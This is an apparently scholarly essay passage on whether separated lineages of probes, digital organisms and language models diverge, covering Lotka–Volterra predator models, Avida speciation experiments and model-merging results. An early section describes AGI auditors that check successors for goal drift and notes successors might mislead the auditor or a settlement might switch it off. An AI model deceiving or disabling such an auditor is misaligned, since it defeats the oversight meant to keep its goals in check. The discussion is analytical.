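Kowald assumes that probes will never change their minds or question their mission, whereas Wiley expects an advanced probe to be at least as intelligent as a human and able to recognize when one of its offspring is dangerously abnormal. Wiley argues that anyone who cannot imagine the runaway scenario happening to a group of brilliant and wise humans exploring the Galaxy should dismiss it for probes too. But wise humans who explored for thousands of years would probably revise their ideas about what the exploration was for, and probes intelligent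 enough to guard against accidental change could also change on purpose.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) make the strongest case against inevitable divergence in *AGI and lock-in*, which addresses this difficulty directly. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, would make it technically feasible to preserve detailed specifications of many different values perfectly, far into the future. They also argue that it would be feasible to build AGI-run institutions that would, with high probability, pursue those values competently for millions of years and plausibly for trillions. AGI could hold complex values in digital form, error correction could keep them intact, and storage in many places could protect them from local disasters. Only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action could then interrupt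 such an institution.

Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how an institution could guard against its AI systems' goals drifting as they learn. The institution would store its original AGI and reload it from time to time to check that the systems now in charge still had their original goals. The essay compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to decide what the American constitution means. According to the essay, entrenched values have always loosened as each generation died, but digital beings need not die.

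A probe could carry such an auditor, so it is feasible for a lineage to keep its values if certain conditions hold. Somebody has to want to preserve the values and set up the auditor before they drift. The original AGI has to understand successors that may be far more capable than itself and may have reasons to mislead it. A mind's goals may also be mixed up with everything else it has learned, in which case the auditor would have to judge them by questions and tests, rather than by comparing two files.

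The exception for intelligent action matters most for minds scattered between stars. An institution on one planet might be strong enough to stop anyone who tried to change it. But settlements light-years apart would each have to police themselves, and one that switched off its auditor could send out thousands of descendants before anyone at home knew.

Shared values would also not keep lineages compatible. Two lineages could keep exactly the same values for a million years while redesigning their hardware and file formats until neither could use the other's parts. They would then be reproductively isolated in the sense used in the first section. They might coexist peacefully, provided their values were impersonal. But if each had inherited the goal of gathering resources for itself, preserving that goal perfectly would make them rivals.

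### Probes that consume other probes

In 2005 Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested that some mutated probes would become predators. A finished probe contains refined materials and working parts, so taking one apart may be the cheapest way to build another. Forgan tested the idea with the Lotka–Volterra equations, the standard model of predators and prey in ecology. In his version, every star has R prey and P predators, both counted in thousands:

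dR/dt = b<sub>R</sub>R(1 − R/K) − d<sub>R</sub>RP − outflow + inflow

dP/dt = b<sub>P</sub>RP − d<sub>P</sub>P − outflow + inflow

The prey multiply at rate b<sub>R</sub> until they approach K, the number the star's resources can support. Encounters with predators reduce their numbers at a rate set by d<sub>R</sub>. The predators multiply only by eating prey, at a rate set by b<sub>P</sub>, and die at rate d<sub>P</sub>. Forgan placed 500 stars in a ring of the Galaxy and linked them with the shortest network that connects them all. The flow of probes along each link rises with their number and speed and falls with distance.

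At a single star with unlimited resources, the populations of predator and prey probes rise and fall in a cycle of 8.6 million years. If the carrying capacity, K, is 20,000, both populations settle at steady levels. A network of stars behaves the same way when all the stars are alike, although it takes 200 to 400 million years to settle if very few probes travel. When growth rates, resources or travel differ from star to star, the populations keep fluctuating. The prey survived in every run, so Forgan concludes that predators cannot explain why nobody has seen a probe.

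The number of surviving prey is less certain. If we ignore travel between stars, the predator population is steady only when R equals d<sub>P</sub>/b<sub>P</sub>. With Forgan's values, that is 1,000 prey per star, a twentieth of what the resources could support. Half a million prey across 500 stars is still a large population, but the figure depends entirely on how fast predators die and how well they turn prey into more predators. Forgan kept both rates fixed in every run, and more efficient predators would leave far fewer prey.

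The prey in this model survive because their predators eat nothing else and starve when prey become scarce. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, find this unrealistic. The original probes could mine asteroids, and a mutation that made a probe attack others would probably not remove that ability. With x prey and y predators, their equations are

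dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx.

The new term Ay is the predators' growth from raw materials, and Bx is the slow conversion of prey into predators by mutation. If A is larger than the death rate γ, the predators now multiply even with no prey to eat. The prey can grow only while y is below (α − B)/β, which is 1.98 with the paper's values. The predators eventually pass that number, and the prey then decline to nothing. The predators then spread about as fast as the original probes would have done. The same happens if the mutation occurs only once.

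This comes close to the second part of the conjecture, since a lineage that has diverged replaces the one it came from. But the winner can be the lineage that makes poorer use of raw materials, because it eats the other one. With the paper's values, the prey grow at a net rate of 0.99 when left alone and the predators at only 0.75. The outcome is due to predation, and the equations cannot show competitive exclusion because neither population uses up the other's raw materials.

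The equations of Chen and colleagues also leave out space, and distance might save some of the prey, the original probes. Wiley points out that probes can hardly catch each other between stars, and that the originals are always moving outwards at top speed. Predators that arise on the eastern side of the expansion cannot overtake the probes heading west before they reach the edge of the Galaxy. The predators might stop the originals from settling the region beyond that side, which Wiley calls a predator shadow. He accepts that perfectly lethal predators would eventually wipe out defenceless prey in a finite galaxy, but he sees no reason to assume that the prey would be defenceless.

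According to Chen and colleagues, sensible engineers would program probes to treat slightly mutated relatives as "self", and a probe becomes a predator when this program breaks down and it no longer recognizes them. Divergence then causes the conflict directly, even if the probes are not completely reproductively isolated. A predator that can install its victim's parts in its own offspring still passes the test of exchanging working parts, while one that melts them down may not.

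Chen and colleagues also advise against the safeguard that Tipler and Wiley recommend, a program that stops a probe from gathering resources when its self-recognition fails. The program would link the two functions, so a single mutation might affect both. That mutation could produce a predator that eats only the original probes, which would trap both populations in the cycles of Forgan's model. Chen and colleagues would keep the functions separate, so that any predator that arose could also live on raw materials and would fill the Galaxy. This is sensible if the aim is to have as many probes as possible, but it would be the disaster that Sagan and Newman wanted to prevent.

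### The race at the frontier

One lineage can also crowd out another without attacking it. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models colonists who send "seeds" to "oases" such as stars, grow there for a while, and then send out more seeds. He assumes that colonists want different things, or can come to, and that each colony decides for itself. In the model, nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so the first seed to land keeps it. The model also assumes that technology has stopped improving and, in its basic version, that all oases are alike.

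Suppose one group of colonies waits 100 years before launching, and its seeds fly 10 light-years at a tenth of light speed. Each step takes 200 years, so the group advances at 5% of light speed. A second group launches after 50 years and advances at 6.7%. After 10,000 years, the second group is about 170 light-years ahead and has first choice of everything beyond. However, it has fewer resources at launch, so it can send fewer seeds, and most seeds die on the way.

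Hanson expresses this trade-off through G, the average number of surviving seeds per colony. G equals the colony's resources at launch, divided by the resources needed to make one seed and by the number of seeds it takes for one to survive. If G were above 1 at the leading edge, some colonists could pull ahead by launching earlier or aiming further, at the expense of slower growth in numbers. The edge is therefore stable only when its colonists travel at the highest average speed that keeps G at 1, so that one seed per colony survives on average, however many are launched.

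At such death rates, tough seeds are extremely valuable. If the danger is the same in every light-year, doubling the average distance a seed survives reduces the number needed to its square root. A journey that requires a trillion plain seeds would require a million of these tougher ones, or a thousand if the distance were doubled again.

Frontier selection is a reason to doubt part of the conjecture. Lineages that had been isolated for a million years, exchanging nothing, would still behave nearly alike at the leading edge, because any that behaved differently would have fallen behind.

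Selection in Hanson's model also puts pressure on locked-in values. A lineage that spends ten years at each star consulting its original AGI will lose the frontier to an otherwise equal lineage that doesn't. But the disadvantage could be small, because a lineage whose ideals take many resources to pursue could expand as fast as any other and pursue them later, at the stars it had already secured. Selection would then shape how minds expand much more than what they do afterwards.

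In Hanson (2008), the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era, because this kind of selection needs uncoordinated competition. If the same restraints were enforced on every ship that left home, there would be no faster lineage for selection to favour, but a single fast ship without them might be enough to start the competition.

The slower lineages survive in this model because, under Hanson's rule, the first to arrive at an oasis keeps it. They keep what they have already settled and lose only the territory they would have reached later. Hanson expects few colonists to remain far behind the frontier and large amounts of resources to go unused in the regions the wave has passed.

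## Digital organisms evolved in separate populations

Nobody has built a self-replicating probe, so the arguments about probes rely on equations. Biologists can test some of the same ideas on programs that already copy themselves.

### How Avida works

Avida is a software system in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processor time. Biologists call the programs digital organisms, though they are far too simple to count as digital minds. *Ecological and Mutation-Order Speciation in Digital Organisms* (Anderson and Harmon, 2014) used Avida to study how one population becomes two.

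An organism's genome is a list of instructions in a simple programming language. The organism runs them in order on its own virtual processor, then starts again from the first. To reproduce, it needs one instruction that reserves memory for an offspring and another, inside a loop, that copies the genome into that memory. Mutations are copying errors, which occur at a rate the experimenter sets. The offspring is placed at random in the population and replaces whatever organism was there. Organisms normally have one parent, but experimenters can switch on a form of sex in which two newborn genomes swap a stretch of instructions.

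Organisms reproduce faster if they can compute logic functions, which Avida's users call tasks. One task is AND, which compares two binary numbers digit by digit and gives 1 only where both have a 1. The programming language has a single logic operation, NAND, which gives the opposite of AND, so organisms have to build every other function from it. For example, P AND Q is (P NAND Q) NAND (P NAND Q). An organism that performs a rewarded task gains "merit". An organism with twice the merit of another runs twice as many instructions in the same time, so it reproduces twice as fast. The experimenters decide which tasks earn merit, but they don't choose which organisms reproduce. Each task can be performed in many ways, and populations that evolve separately often find different ones.

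### Same environment or different ones

Populations can split because they adapt to different environments, which biologists call ecological speciation. They can also split in identical environments if different, incompatible mutations happen to spread in each. Nosil and Flaxman (2010) examine this second process in *Conditions for mutation-order speciation*. Anderson and Harmon compared the two processes directly.

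The researchers first let a population of up to 10,000 organisms, each with 200 instructions, evolve for about 42,000 generations in an environment that rewarded nine tasks. They then took random samples of 2,000 organisms, split each sample into halves of 1,000, and let the halves evolve for about 850 generations. In one condition, both halves stayed in the ancestral environment. In another, both moved to the same new environment. In the third, the halves moved to different new environments that had no rewarded tasks in common. Each new environment rewarded either two tasks or 34.

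The migration rate was the chance that an offspring would be born in the other half. Anderson and Harmon used eight rates, from 0 to 0.5. At a rate of 0.5, the halves are effectively one population. They ran each treatment 20 times, for a total of 1,120 runs. A rate of 0.01 means about ten migrants into each half per generation, well above the one per generation that is enough to keep populations fairly similar in Wright's island model.

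At the end of each run, the researchers picked 1,000 random pairs, one organism from each half, and made a hybrid from each pair by exchanging one stretch of the genome. They did not add the hybrids to the population. They compared each hybrid's fitness with each parent's in that parent's own environment and averaged the two results. A score of 1 means the hybrid did as well as its parents.

| Environments of the two halves | Hybrid fitness, no migration | Hybrid fitness, 1% migration | Differentiation index, no migration | Differentiation index, 1% migration |
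|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both ancestral | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Both the same new one | about 0.83 | over 0.98 | 0.30–0.42 | 0.02–0.03 |
| Two different new ones | about 0.55 | almost as low as without migration | 0.32–0.42 | 0.14–0.27 |

Halves that stayed in the ancestral environment without migration became genetically very different, with an index of 0.31, but their hybrids worked almost perfectly. Halves in different environments that rewarded two tasks had nearly the same index, 0.32, but their hybrids performed much worse. Anderson and Harmon found that about 90% of the mutational differences between populations had no effect on fitness, and they conclude that researchers have to measure reproductive isolation directly. Researchers would probably have to do the same for digital minds, because counting the lines of code or weights that differ between two lineages would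 reveal little about whether they can still exchange working parts.

When both halves faced the same new environment, a migration rate of 1% almost eliminated their isolation. A mutation that helps in one half also helps in the other, so it spreads once a migrant brings it. In one environment, isolation disappeared even at a rate of 0.00001, or eight or nine migrants into each half over the entire run. Anderson and Harmon suspect that a very beneficial mutation crossed over and took hold in both halves. They conclude that populations under the same pressures probably need almost no migration between them to diverge.

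Reproductive isolation withstood migration much better when the two halves of a population lived in different environments, because a mutation that helps with the tasks in one environment is of little use in the other. Migration of 10% brought hybrid fitness back to 0.97 when each environment rewarded two tasks, but only to 0.74 when each rewarded 34.

Given these results, the conjecture should account for both how much settlements of digital minds communicate and what they want from their successors. A few useful updates could be enough to keep two settlements compatible if they want the same things, but settlements that want very different things could split even while adopting many of each other's updates.

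### Why the hybrids failed

Some hybrids failed because their parents' contributions interfered with each other. Anderson and Harmon detected this by putting each contribution separately into the ancestral genome. If one contribution could perform a task there but the whole hybrid could not, the two must have been interfering. They found interference in about 27% of hybrids between halves from different two-task environments, and in 8% and 13% of hybrids from the two shared environments.

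Other hybrids could not perform all the tasks they needed. A hybrid between organisms from different two-task environments had to perform all four tasks to do well in both, and fewer than 10% could. Most had inherited one or two tasks from one parent and none from the other. Such a hybrid may do well in one parent's environment, so the average of 0.55 includes both broken organisms and organisms suited to only one environment. Genomes in this experiment also had a fixed length, so each inserted stretch replaced another. Digital minds could often avoid this loss by adding a foreign module without deleting one of their own.

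Anderson and Harmon also made hybrids by choosing each of the 200 instructions at random from either parent. With this finer mixing, hybrid fitness fell by a further 33–53%, and sharing an environment made much less difference. Even halves that had stayed in the ancestral environment showed some isolation. The instructions for a task tend to be close together, so exchanging a single stretch often moves a complete working unit and hides incompatibilities within it. Averaging the weights of two AI models is more like the finer mixing, so averaging might stop working while the models could still exchange whole modules.

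Populations can also become incompatible by repairing the same kind of damage in different ways. In *Mechanisms of Adaptation and Speciation*, Anderson (2013) introduced harmful mutations into digital organisms and let populations evolve until they had recovered. Populations with a common ancestor then produced hybrids that were less fit than those from undamaged control populations, although all the populations had evolved in the same environment. The severity of the original damage made no significant difference. Similarly, a software patch written for one workaround can fail in a program that uses another.

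Anderson prevented mutations from reversing, whereas a digital mind with an archive could undo a harmful change. But another of his experiments suggests that doing so would help only for a time. Once enough repairs had accumulated, undoing the original mutation no longer helped, because the repairs interacted badly with the restored version.

Anderson also tested the snowball effect that Orr had predicted. The number of clashes between pairs of variants increased with the square of time, but the share of hybrids that could not survive increased only linearly. Anderson found that variants elsewhere in the genome could offset these clashes. Lineages may therefore stay compatible for longer than the number of possible clashes suggests.

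### Splitting without separation

A population can split into distinct types without physical separation. In *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms*, Chow, Wilke and colleagues (2004) kept 3,000 organisms in one well-mixed population and rewarded them for performing nine tasks. Each task used its own resource, which flowed in at a constant rate, and the reward for a task fell as more organisms performed it. Every run started from an organism that could reproduce but perform no tasks. The inflow rate varied between runs over six orders of magnitude, with 25 runs at each level.

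Up to six types evolved and coexisted, and diversity was highest when resources flowed in at an intermediate rate. When resources were very scarce, computing a task took more than it gave back, and the organisms went on living like their ancestor. When resources were extremely abundant, the type that reproduced fastest took over by using only the simplest tasks. In between, any type that became common used up its own resources, while rare types still had plenty. In one community of six types, each used more of at least one resource than any other type did. One type lived on a single resource, and another used five.

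These types could coexist because they lived on different resources. Populations that evolve in isolation don't necessarily differ in this way. Two of Anderson and Harmon's halves that had adapted to the same environment could produce poor hybrids and still depend on exactly the same tasks, so they would compete closely if they met again.

Competition for several scarce resources therefore produced coexistence rather than the displacement that the conjecture predicts, although a new type occasionally displaced two existing ones at once. A single type won when resources were most abundant. This may be because the population was capped at 3,000, so organisms still had to compete for places. Digital minds with plenty of electricity but a fixed number of processors might be in a similar position.

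Chow and colleagues' organisms reproduced asexually and could not have blended even if they were compatible, so the study did not examine reproductive isolation. Digital minds that lived side by side and exchanged parts freely might not stay as distinct. Anderson and Harmon's organisms did exchange parts, and with two tasks per environment, 10% migration restored hybrid fitness almost completely.

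### Islands that engineers build

Engineers sometimes separate populations on purpose to keep a search from settling too early on one idea. In evolutionary program search, a language model takes the place of mutation and sexual recombination. The model receives one or more earlier programs and writes a new one, which an automatic evaluator scores.

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023) introduced a system of this kind called FunSearch. One of its programs builds a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, beating the previous record of 496. FunSearch keeps its programs in separate populations, called islands, that evolve independently. From time to time, it clears the islands with the lowest-scoring programs and restarts them with better ones.

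The researchers tested the system with only one island, on a problem whose complete solution has 3,003 vectors. The normal system found the complete solution in two of five runs, while the one-island version found large partial solutions but never the complete one. This is weak evidence by itself, because even if the islands made no difference, two successes in ten runs would both come from the normal system about 22% of the time. But the normal system's average score was also higher.

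AlphaEvolve extended FunSearch's approach to a wider range of programs. *Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down* (2026) adapted AlphaEvolve to shorten prompts for language models. Six separate populations, called islands, form a ring, and at fixed intervals the system copies each island's best programs to its two neighbours. A good program therefore needs at least three exchanges to reach the opposite side of the ring, which gives the other islands time to evolve different programs.

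*Adaptive Graph-of-Islands Evolution for Automatic Feature Engineering with LLMs* (2026) gives a more detailed test, using a system that searches for useful input variables for prediction models. The variant with a single population did worst of the ten tested because it converged too early on a few dominant patterns. Exchanging programs between separate populations, or islands, at fixed intervals wasted transfers on islands that were still making progress. Choosing the source islands at random was worse still, because unrelated programs disrupted populations that had adapted to their own part of the problem. Adding islands does not always help, though. In *AdaEvolve* (2026), five islands did better than two on a signal-processing task but worse on packing circles.

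These systems show that partial isolation can preserve variety, and a society of digital minds might keep some of its groups apart for the same reason. They do not show that the groups would become reproductively isolated. Programs on every island have to accept the same kind of input and satisfy the same evaluator, so a program from one island will run on any other. These shared requirements are much like the fixed interface that distant settlements might agree on. FunSearch also resets islands that fall behind, but nobody would be able to reset a settlement at another star.

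### Programs that choose what to adopt

Mating in Avida is random, so organisms can't choose whether to accept a migrant's genes. A newer kind of program search leaves that choice to a language model. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) puts each island under the control of an AI agent that edits a program, runs its own experiments on it and submits new versions for scoring. The tests used three islands in a ring, so each island neighboured both of the others. After a set number of submissions, the system offers the agent its neighbours' best programs, except any it has already seen, and the agent can use or ignore them.

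Whitlock and McCauley distinguish travel from gene flow. Under that distinction, a program offered to an agent has only traveled, and gene flow occurs when the agent builds it into its own program. Peng and colleagues found that the agents' experiments improved the results, but they did not compare exchange by choice with automatic exchange. It is therefore unknown whether agents that choose which programs to adopt would mix more or less than Avida's organisms.

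Digital minds could also produce better variations than random mutation does. FunSearch normally needed about two million programs to find the complete solution. When the researchers replaced its language model with random changes to the code, no run came within 240 vectors of that solution, even after more than 50 million programs. Minds that redesign themselves might therefore diverge in far fewer generations than the 850 in Anderson and Harmon's runs.

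The same ability could repair hybrids. FunSearch's language model reads two programs and writes a third, whereas Avida cuts and joins genomes regardless of what they do. Digital minds may therefore keep the ability to combine their parts for longer than Anderson and Harmon's figures suggest.

The effect of different environments is more likely to carry over beyond Avida, since it depends on heredity and selection rather than on the program's details. Anderson and Harmon cite a similar result in yeast. Hybrids between populations from salty and low-glucose conditions had about 87% of their parents' fitness, while hybrids between populations from the same conditions were as fit as their parents.

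In Avida, however, the experimenters decide which tasks earn a reward. Digital minds could set their own criteria for a good successor and later revise them. Two settlements might start with the same code and criteria and still come to want different things. Regular updates would then do much less to keep them from diverging.

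## Language models that can no longer be merged

Unlike Avida's organisms, which exist only for research, language models are in daily use. Developers constantly make new models from old ones, so researchers can check whether lineages of working AI systems become incompatible.

### Family trees of published models

The model repository Hugging Face listed 3,192,960 models on its *Models* page in late October 2026. Developers can derive a new model from an old one in several ways. Fine-tuning continues the old model's training on new data. An adapter adds a small set of new weights and leaves the old ones unchanged. Quantization rounds the weights so that the model needs less memory. Distillation trains one model to imitate another's outputs. Model merging combines two or more models into one, usually by averaging their weights, so a merged model has more than one parent.

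*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses recorded parentage to draw family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. The tree of IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, has 147 members in five generations. IBM's original has eighteen children, thirteen of which are quantized versions. Only two of the children, both fine-tunes, have descendants.

Laufer and colleagues then compared related models by their published descriptions, which list traits such as licence, language and task. Members of a family resembled each other more than random pairs did, but two fine-tunes of the same parent were also more alike than either was to the parent. Random changes would have the opposite effect, since siblings would differ by two sets of changes and a child and its parent by only one, so developers must have been changing their models in similar directions.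 For instance, when a child's licence differed from its parent's, 84% of the changes fit a single ordering that runs roughly from commercial licences to permissive ones. Lineages can change in parallel when their makers want similar things, although matching descriptions don't prove that the models' parts would still work together.

Descent also leaves a trace in what models write. *PhyloLM* (2024) reconstructs family trees from models' outputs alone and places the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Pythia, Qwen and Bloom families on distinct branches. For five models of the Mistral family, the reconstructed tree was very close to the true one except at the root.

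The largest family is Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, but its size depends on how one counts. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives in March, or over 200,000 if every model with a Qwen tag is included. Its August report, quoted by Constellation Research, gave 151,448, with 180 to 210 more appearing each day. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 in a statement reported by Fortune (2026). *hf derivatives monthly*, a dataset on Hugging Face, divides 134,553 Qwen derivatives into 94,320 adapters, 28,908 fine-tunes, 9,564 quantized versions and 1,761 others. Its column for merged models contains only zeros, but it evidently misses them, because *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) includes some merges in its map of 143 Qwen relatives. Still, Laufer and colleagues found merging much rarer than the other forms of derivation they counted.

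According to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, a growing share of fine-tunes in 2025 were built on base models from five makers, even though many more organisations were releasing models. The 200 most downloaded models on Hugging Face also account for almost half of all downloads. Many of these models descend from others, but none have been separated for long, so researchers have to study separation by creating it in experiments.

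### What a lineage keeps when it learns from its own output

When each generation of models trains on the output of the last, verified real examples preserve diversity much as migrants do in an island population. Gilestro derives this from a mathematical model that represents knowledge as 1,000 items, each with a probability. A child model learns from n examples drawn from its parent and m verified real ones, then assigns each item a probability equal to its frequency in the combined examples. He measures diversity by H, the chance that two random draws from a model's distribution are different items.

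The long-run level of H depends on how often two random draws from the pool differ. There are (n + m)<sup>2</sup> equally likely pairs of draws. In n(n − 1) of them, the draws are two separate inherited examples, which differ with the parent's probability H. In 2nm + m(m − 1) of them, the draws are two separate examples of which at least one is real. These differ on average with probability H*, the diversity of the real source. In the remaining pairs, both draws are the same example and cannot differ. Diversity stops changing when the child's H equals the parent's, which gives

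H = H* × m(2n + m − 1)/(n + 2nm + m<sup>2</sup>).

When m is much smaller than n, this is close to H* × 2m/(2m + 1), the same share that an island with m migrants keeps in Wright's model. Diversity rises smoothly with m, so there is no threshold at which a lineage becomes safe.

Trained networks depart from this model in both directions. Gilestro's digit-drawing network exaggerated whatever was common, so it needed about twice the share of real data that the exact model did. Networks that produced sequences assigned some probability to items they had never seen, and lost variety more slowly than the model predicts. The choice of real examples matters too. When he divided the items into ten topics and spent the whole budget on one of them, about half of that topic's rare items survived, compared with 7% when he spread the same budget evenly.

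This suggests that the outside world can partly replace migration in keeping separated digital minds similar. If two settlements never exchange a message but keep checking their knowledge against the same physics, what they know about physics should stay similar. But no observation can show that "yes/no" is a better way to answer than "1/2", so nothing keeps the conventions of lineages without contact similar unless they agreed beforehand to keep them fixed.

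### When averaging two networks fails

Two networks can behave almost identically, yet averaging their weights can produce a useless network. Suppose one network has a hidden unit that responds to loops, followed by one that responds to straight strokes, and a second network has learned the same two detectors in the opposite order. Both recognize digits equally well, but averaging them unit by unit mixes loop detectors with stroke detectors and spoils both. Renumbering the second network's units before averaging fixes this. In many networks, the units can also differ in scale, because doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the result unchanged. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) notes that moving in a straight line from one model's weights to another's usually fails, but often works once researchers allow for such symmetries.

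Gilestro used this kind of alignment to test whether some merges fail for a deeper reason. He measured the barrier between two networks, which is how much worse their average performs than the networks themselves. For small image classifiers that had learned the same task from different random starts, alignment reduced the barrier from 0.04 to 0.001, so almost all of it had come from how their units were numbered and scaled. He then trained pairs on the same images but relabelled some of the classes for one network, so that the two learned conflicting answers. Alignment barely lowered their barrier, from 0.502 to 0.497. As he increased the share of classes in conflict, the merged network's accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.03.

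Some loss is unavoidable because one network cannot give the same image two labels. The merged network could in principle have kept one parent's labels and been fully correct by them, but averaging produced a network that was rarely right.

In the genetic account of Bateson, Dobzhansky and Muller, incompatible changes are each harmless in their own population. Gilestro tried to produce this kind of isolation by training pairs of networks without any contradiction between them. Each network learned classes that the other lacked and had its own convention for inputs. No isolation appeared, even when this training continued for up to 6.4 times the length of the original training. The barrier left after alignment was 0.000 throughout. Each specialist had forgotten the other's classes and scored about 0.50 alone, but the network made by averaging the two scored 0.955.

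Language models behaved similarly. Two specialists learned opposite conventions for requests to sort a list without a stated direction. At full conflict, the merged model scored 0.02, 0.12 and 0.16 on these requests in three runs, while the parent models scored 0.23 to 0.25. The parents were weak to begin with, so the drop is less striking than in the image networks. Specialists in unrelated skills merged better the longer they had trained. The merged model's accuracy on the parents' tasks rose from 0.76 with 1 pass through the training data to 0.95 with 12.

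If contradictions between parent models break a merge, asking both parents the same questions should help predict the damage. Gilestro tested this on 39 pairs of specialized language models. The share of questions on which the parents disagreed had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the accuracy lost in merging, while the distance between their weights had no detectable relation to it. This agrees with the results from Avida, where most genetic differences between populations had no effect on fitness. Another weight-based measure, the similarity in direction of the parents' changes, at first had a higher correlation of 0.60. That fell to 0.03 after he added pairs that shared training data without conflicting, so the measure had reflected shared data. Disagreement between parents still leaves much of the accuracy loss unexplained, and with so few pairs, the differences between the predictors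 were not statistically significant.

### Six generations of merging

Lineages that keep learning and combining might behave differently from a pair that merges once, so Gilestro ran three lineages of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters for six generations. In each generation, every lineage learned one new skill from a public dataset, such as answering science questions or working out what a pronoun refers to. All three lineages learned the same six skills, but in different orders. Training changed only an adapter added to the base model, and each child continued training its parent's adapter. Each child trained on 300 examples of the new skill and 150 from earlier skills, which kept it from forgetting the earlier ones.

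He compared several rules for merging, with three runs of each.

| Merging rule | Final accuracy over six skills |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 0.80 |
| Merge only if the result beats the unchanged parent | 0.79 |
| Merge through generation 2, then stop | 0.79 |
| Merge with the lineage's own ancestor from three generations earlier | 0.66 |
| Merge with another lineage every generation | 0.27 |

For three generations, lineages forced to merge with another lineage performed about as well as those that never merged, but their performance then fell from 0.65 to 0.27. Merging with a lineage's own ancestor worked much better, because the ancestor lacked only the newest skills and shared all the conventions its descendant had inherited. Gilestro counts this as one of two ways to avoid the collapse, but these lineages still did considerably worse than those that never merged.

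Lineages that could refuse merges began with a score of 0.68, against 0.60 for those that never merged, because partners brought skills that a lineage had not yet learned. This advantage disappeared as every lineage acquired every skill. Lineages that could refuse merges refused 44% of them in the first generation and 100% in the sixth, by which point they had stopped exchanging weights even though nothing kept them apart. But once Gilestro controlled for generation, refusals did not depend on how much a partner had to offer, and stopping merges after generation 2 worked just as well. Replacing the worst lineage with a copy of the best after each generation made little difference to the final scores.

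Two of the six datasets had conflicting conventions, as one required answers of "yes" or "no" and the other "1" or "2". To find out whether this conflict determined when the collapse began, Gilestro repeated the experiment with both datasets in the first two generations, and again with both in the last two. In the first version, the accuracy of lineages forced to merge dipped, recovered by generation 3 and collapsed from generation 5. In the second, it collapsed from generation 4, before the conflicting datasets were introduced. These lineages finished with accuracies of 0.28 and 0.39 respectively, compared with 0.80 and 0.78 for lineages that never merged.

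Gilestro concludes that conflicting conventions determine how much each merge reduces performance, while a second factor, which grows with each generation, determines when lineages stop recovering. That factor could be the age of the adapters or the number of skills they hold. The two rose together in every version, so their effects can't be separated.

This finding does not fit well with his claim that merging fails because of conflicting conventions. When the conflict was introduced late, lineages collapsed before they reached it, and it was the only contradiction he had planned. They may have picked up other contradictions by learning the same skill in slightly different ways, or repeated averaging may itself do damage. The collapse also affected lineages in constant contact, while those left alone did well, so it is evidence about the harm done by exchange rather than the effects of separation.

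### Why separated lineages might still stop merging

In these experiments, separate training alone never made two lineages unable to merge. If that held generally, settlements could spend a very long time without contact and still be able to merge when they met. The first part of the conjecture would then be wrong that separation alone is enough to isolate lineages.

But separation also removes the pressure to choose the same conventions. Gilestro expects contradictions to accumulate whenever lineages adopt conventions independently. Suppose two lineages meet the same new kinds of question, and each lineage randomly picks one of two equally good ways to answer each kind. They will disagree on about half of the questions, or about nine-tenths if there are ten equally good ways. Experiments on groups of agents can test how often AI systems adopt their own conventions.

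Gilestro compares these contradictory conventions to alternative variants of one gene, since a model can hold only one of them. They differ somewhat from the incompatibilities in the classic genetic account, where variants of two different genes clash. Their number should therefore grow in proportion to the number of conventions that two lineages have chosen separately, without the snowball effect that Orr derived. The contradictions should also be easier to repair. An engineer could find them by asking both models the same questions, then retrain one model on the other's convention before merging. An ordinary merge would fail, but the two lineages would be isolated only until someone made the repair.

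The evidence is thin. It comes from a preprint by a single author, who directed the work while Claude models wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted the text. Most of the language-model comparisons rest on three to five runs, with models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Both parents in each language-model merge shared a frozen base, so only a small adapter could diverge. The image networks could diverge more, but 6.4 times the original training of a small network is a poor substitute for thousands of years of redesign.

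Gilestro also cites contrary reports from other researchers that longer specialist training harms merging, and that models that have diverged far from a shared base keep a barrier to merging even after alignment. Divergence may therefore prevent merging in some cases but need not do so in all.

Aligning separately trained models so that they can be merged seems to work beyond small networks. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports meaningful mixtures of independently trained image and language models, up to about a billion parameters. *Transport and Merge* (2026) describes a way to merge models with different architectures by comparing how they respond to a small set of inputs, then using the parts that correspond to combine their weights. The method improved models for specialist fields and for languages with little training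 data. Models therefore do not strictly need a shared base to be merged. Contradictory conventions would remain a problem, because knowing which units correspond does not determine which answer the merged model should give.

### Other ways to pass on abilities

Lineages that cannot merge can still share abilities through routing, in which somebody keeps both models and sends each question to the one trained for it. Gilestro compared routing with averaging on deliberately hard tasks, using a base model with 7 billion parameters. Routing scored 0.50, while averaging scored 0.41, the same as the best single specialist. On easier tasks, merged specialists of the same size scored 0.87, against 0.81 for their best parent. Averaging works less well on hard tasks because it dilutes a skill that only one parent has.

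Routing can also handle opposite conventions if the router can identify which one the user expects. But it doesn't combine the two models into an offspring, so it is more like trade between lineages than gene flow.

Distillation produces offspring, and it can work across different base models because the student needs only the teacher's outputs. The two models can differ in architecture and number of units. A developer can also rewrite the examples before training, for instance by changing every "1" to "yes", so conflicting conventions are less of an obstacle than in averaging. Training on model outputs is already common. Gilestro cites documented cases in which synthetic data made up over 98% of the data used for alignment, the stage of training that shapes how a model behaves.

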